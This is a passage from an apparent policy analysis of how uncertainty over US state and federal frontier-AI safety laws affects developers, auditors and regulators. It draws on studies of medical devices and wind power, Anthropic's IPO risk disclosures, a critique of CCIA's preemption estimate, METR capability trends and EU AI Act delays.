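| Chance that the duty disappears | Cost of preparing now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $31.5 million |
| 25% | $20 million | $26.3 million |
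| 43% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 60% | $20 million | $14 million |

The threshold rises if some of the preparation is useful even without an audit. If better security logs and test records were worth $8 million to the company, for example, waiting would make financial sense only when the chance of repeal exceeded about 56 percent.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace the Illinois audit with a federal annual audit, and most of the preparation would serve for both. The company should therefore consider the chance that no audit duty will apply, which is lower than the chance that the Illinois law is displaced. On these figures, most large developers should prepare now.

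At least one developer prepared to follow a state law despite the threat of a federal challenge. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic published its plan for complying with California's SB 53 on December 19, 2025. Eight days earlier, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The decision to comply was probably easy, since Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023 and had little new to build. Businesses that prepared early for Colorado's 2024 act fared worse, because the state repealed most of what they had prepared for.

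### Evidence from medical devices and wind farms

No one has yet measured how uncertainty over frontier AI rules affects developers, but economists have studied regulatory uncertainty in other industries. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, examined how long the US Food and Drug Administration took to approve high-risk medical devices, such as coronary stents. The first device in each new category spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in approval than later ones, which implies about 28 months against 21. Stern put the cost of the delay at upwards of 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage* gives the delay's cost as $6.7 million and the average total cost as $94 million.

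Stern found that device approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, but fell meaningfully once the agency had published objective guidelines. This suggests that much of the delay for the first device arose because nobody had yet settled what an application should contain.

Stern also found that small firms were less likely to pioneer new types of device. Smith School of Business' *counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* reports that the share of companies short of money was between 25 and 52 percent lower among pioneers than among the firms that followed. Delay is one plausible reason, because a small firm has less cash to cover its expenses while it waits. But small firms may also avoid new types of device because the research costs too much, and Stern claims only that the pattern is consistent with the regulatory explanation.

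Kira Fabrizio's research more directly addresses the problem of rules that may not last. Many states have a renewable portfolio standard, which requires electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from sources such as wind. Building a wind farm to profit from such a law is risky because the farm lasts for decades, cannot be moved, and loses much of its value if the state weakens or repeals the law.

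To find out which states investors had reason to distrust, Fabrizio looked at a different policy. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight of them later repealed those laws. The study then compared how much new renewable capacity companies built in each group of states, using data from 1990 to 2010. Fabrizio (2011), in *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, a set of slides from before publication, gave these averages for states that adopted a renewable standard:

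| New renewable capacity per year | Before the standard | After the standard | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that had not repealed restructuring | 28 megawatts | 204 megawatts | 176 megawatts |
| States that had repealed it | 45 megawatts | 108 megawatts | 63 megawatts |

Investment rose nearly three times as much in the states that had kept their commitments. The gap remained after Fabrizio adjusted for electricity prices, politics and other differences between states. It appeared only in the building needed to meet a state's own target, not in building to meet demand from elsewhere in the region, which does not depend on one state's law. In the published version, *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, Fabrizio (2013) concludes that perceived instability reduces new investment and undermines the policy's goals.

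The evidence is limited because only eight states had repealed their restructuring laws, and a state that reverses one policy may differ from its neighbors in other ways that deter investors. Fabrizio looked for such differences and found none, but asked whether the results from electricity would apply to other industries.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Uncertain safety rules are unlikely to hold back the building of frontier models the way uncertain energy rules held back wind power. The wind farms depended on the rule for their income, whereas customers pay for Claude or ChatGPT whether or not a state requires a safety framework. Investors do not seem to have been deterred either. In October 2026, four months after the government's order had taken Anthropic's newest models offline, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company's value was expected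 to top $1 trillion.

Fabrizio's finding applies better to spending that pays off only if a rule lasts, such as spending on audit records, reporting systems and compliance staff. These items are a small part of a developer's budget but most of what a safety law requires. If companies withhold this spending, the public loses more from the uncertainty than the companies do.

Stern's finding needs more adjustment, because no US law makes a developer get approval before releasing a model. The closest equivalent is the government's testing of new models, and OpenAI took GPT-5.6 through it before officials had designed the process. Later developers should find testing easier if the agencies publish what they test for. Similarly, an example of an acceptable safety framework would help developers that must describe their precautions "in detail" in New York, and the officials who have to judge those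 frameworks.

The finding about small firms probably matters least for frontier safety, because the main state duties there apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It matters more for laws like Colorado's, which cover any business that uses software to make certain decisions about people.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares to the public must warn buyers about the risks to its business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, is the most detailed recent account by a frontier developer of the risks it sees from government. Its risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, by CBS News' count.

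Anthropic listed a changing and uncertain regulatory and political environment among those risks, according to the Italian technology site TuttoTech in *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026). The company told investors that officials might single it out for its positions on AI safety by investigating it, enforcing rules more strictly against it than against competitors, or treating it worse in public contracts and employees' visa applications. Such treatment could affect which models it releases, where it operates and which customers it serves. Anthropic also described the June export restrictions and warned that similar actions could recur, Reuters reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), based on an earlier look at the prospectus.

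Anthropic is fighting a Defense Department decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In the filing, the company also said the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, give them up, or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Bernanke's argument applies to these customers. A hospital that builds its records system around a model loses that work if the government switches the model off, so it has a reason to wait until the risk is clearer. The courts have not yet settled the dispute. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

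These warnings are weak evidence of how large the risk is. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks. They have reason to, because shareholders can sue over a risk they left out. Anthropic's quarrel with the administration also makes it an unusual case.

The filing does not separate the cost of uncertain rules from the cost of strict ones. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places move faster. A clear and demanding federal statute would reduce the risk from uncertain rules but increase the risk from strict ones, and investors cannot tell from the filing's list of risks which would cost the company more.

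### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known figure for the cost of state AI laws is still the $600 billion that CCIA, a technology trade group, expects the federal government to gain by overriding them. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, calculated it in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) by adding two amounts.

The smaller figure is $39 billion saved on federal contracts. Wagener takes a CCIA finding that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive and assumes, with no study behind the number, that uniform rules would raise AI use in professional services firms by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 3 percent. The government spends about $1.3 trillion on such firms over ten years, and 3 percent of that is $39 billion.

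The larger amount, $561 billion in extra tax revenue, is based on a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. Wagener spread the gain over the decade and assumed that the Treasury would collect 17.3 percent of it. But Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, while CCIA's table labels the higher path as output "With Federal Preemption of State AI Regs". Wagener therefore credits the entire gain to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. CCIA itself claims only that adoption "would likely slow significantly". If state laws reduced AI's benefits by a tenth, the same method would give $56 billion.

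The figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had estimated savings of up to $269 billion. The contract savings were larger then, at $65 billion, because he assumed a 25 percent productivity gain. The tax revenue was much smaller, at $204 billion, because he counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year instead of letting the gains build up. Letting them build up is the better method, but state law did not change enough between May and November to explain why the estimated cost more than doubled.

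CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills, and expects each state to keep passing two or three a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws". Some state laws do conflict or overlap awkwardly, but the three frontier safety laws, which came from the same template, do not. The estimate also leaves out the benefit of any harm the state laws prevent.

Data privacy offers a better-grounded comparison. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors light regulation, built a model from changes in industries' earnings after states passed privacy laws. ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) put the cost of California's law at about $78 billion a year, of which $32 billion fell on other states. Only three states had such laws at the time, so the projection to all fifty had little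 evidence behind it. The out-of-state share is still the strongest part of the argument for a national rule, because California's legislators have little reason to consider costs to businesses in other states.

### A regulator's calendar

Uncertainty also burdens officials, largely in lost time. Suppose the next Congress passes a frontier safety law, Trump signs it on July 1, 2027, and it gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the rules, as the FRONTIER Act would. The rules would be due on December 28, 2027.

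The models would keep changing in the meantime. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

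The due date is a little over 13 months after that report's publication on November 20, 2026. If the pace held, task length would double 3.7 times in that period, growing about thirteenfold. It would grow about fourfold before the president signed the bill and a further threefold while Commerce wrote the rules. If a model could do 27 hours of work in November 2026, its successor could do about 350 hours by the due date, or nearly nine weeks of full-time work.

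The pace may not hold, and METR's measure may overstate it. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with answers a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier, and that OpenAI's internal figures for June to October show much slower growth than a projection of METR's chart. If task length doubled every 7.2 months instead, it would grow only about 3.6 times by the due date. Even then, officials would still be writing rules for models that did not exist when Congress drafted the law.

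Agencies might also finish late, because they normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them before issuing a final one, and 180 days leaves little room for that. The FTC released only a draft of its policy statement on state AI laws, 16 weeks after the date in Trump's order.

### CAISI and the supply of auditors

CAISI is the most likely source of expertise for writing and enforcing the rules. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for it for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, MeriTalk reported, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in its annual spending bills. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, so the first of those years has already started.

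Even the full amount would be small next to the companies CAISI would help oversee. Anthropic took in more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq*, or $100 million in a little over a day. CAISI does not need to match a developer's budget, but it needs people who can tell a sound safety test from a poor one, and the developers want to hire the same people. It has to recruit them without a statute that guarantees the office will exist in two years.

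Auditors face the choice that Fabrizio studied, whether to invest while the rules may still change. To audit frontier developers, a firm must train specialists and build secure facilities before it earns anything from them. An Illinois law will create demand for its services in 2028, but Congress could displace that law, and California may decide to license auditors and assign them to companies itself. A firm that builds for one of these systems may not qualify under another. The sensible response for a single firm is to stay small until the rules settle.

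That response makes the developers' problem worse. Six companies agreed under the White House accord to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. If few firms have trained staff by 2028, late starters will pay more, as in the invented example, where the cost rises from $20 million to $35 million. The pool of experienced evaluators appears small. METR, one of the best-known organizations in the field, lists eleven contributors on its November report, which covers one aspect of what models can do.

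Congress could encourage auditors to invest without settling the whole dispute over state law. If a federal auditing license were valid in every state that required an audit, a firm could train its staff once and sell audits nationwide, whether or not federal law let states set stricter rules.

### Europe's moving dates

A statute does not guarantee predictability either. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start of most duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The act specifies the duties, dates and enforcers, and has no expiry date.

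The technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the duties were not ready in time. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying the duties until the standards were available, with a latest possible start date. The European Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates and moved the start to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, they moved it from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies that had hurried to meet the 2026 date had spent money early on duties whose details were still unsettled.

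The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which cover the frontier companies, began on time in August 2025, about three weeks after the Commission published a code of practice explaining how to comply. The two cases also differ because the high-risk duties affect far more industries, but the contrast fits Stern's finding that published guidance makes a large difference. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* similarly treats missing guidance on applications as an obstacle separate from the difficulty of the technology, and finds that gaps in knowledge burden start-ups most.

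The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness in its schedule. If Commerce set the minimum requirements for safety frameworks late, the companies' deadline would not move, and they would have to write their frameworks without knowing the standard. Congress could instead count the companies' deadline from the release of the final rule, but then a department that disliked the law could delay it indefinitely by not finishing the rule. A fixed date with published interim guidance would be safer.

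### Whether to wait

One argument for waiting is that Congress would be writing permanent rules for a technology whose abilities even METR says are "getting harder to measure". A mistake in a federal law would affect the whole country rather than one state, and a Congress that takes years to pass a law may take as long to fix it. Colorado, by contrast, corrected the mistake in its act before the act took effect.

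Waiting also lets states test different rules. By 2029 it should be possible to compare Illinois, which will have required outside audits for a year, with California and New York under their current laws. Hung also argues that federal attempts to override state AI laws would centralize authority and weaken the states' own ability to regulate.

The experiments will yield less information than they could, because the three laws are so alike that audits are the only large difference to study. California also keeps its incident reports from the public. Waiting produces better information only if someone collects it, so the argument for waiting to learn more supports early reporting rules, even if it counts against detailed safety standards.

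Bullock argues for starting now because an agency needs years to learn how to run a complex program. He thinks AI could have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the country may need demanding regulation, which he thinks only the federal government could carry out. A government that waits until the danger is obvious will have to improvise, and he cites the June export order as an example.

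He also thinks a statute would be worth having even under officials who did little with it, because their successors could use its powers after a serious incident. That is a reasonable answer to doubts about the present commerce secretary, but only if the law leaves states free to act in the meantime. Bullock opposed the June draft because it did not. Congress passes laws much less easily than states do, and he worried that it might lock in a 2026 framework that would not suit later models.

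The two arguments apply to different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Waiting makes most sense for standards that nobody yet knows how to apply, such as the FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It makes little sense for hiring. If the government hires experts now and AI turns out to be less dangerous than Bullock fears, it will have spent perhaps $100 million a year on people it could use elsewhere. If it waits and he is right, it will not be able to hire and train them in the 180 days a new law would allow.

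Funding CAISI would also avoid the dispute over preemption that has stopped the other bills, since paying federal scientists doesn't override any state law. Congress could do it in an ordinary spending bill, and appropriators will start work on the next one within weeks of the new Congress taking office.
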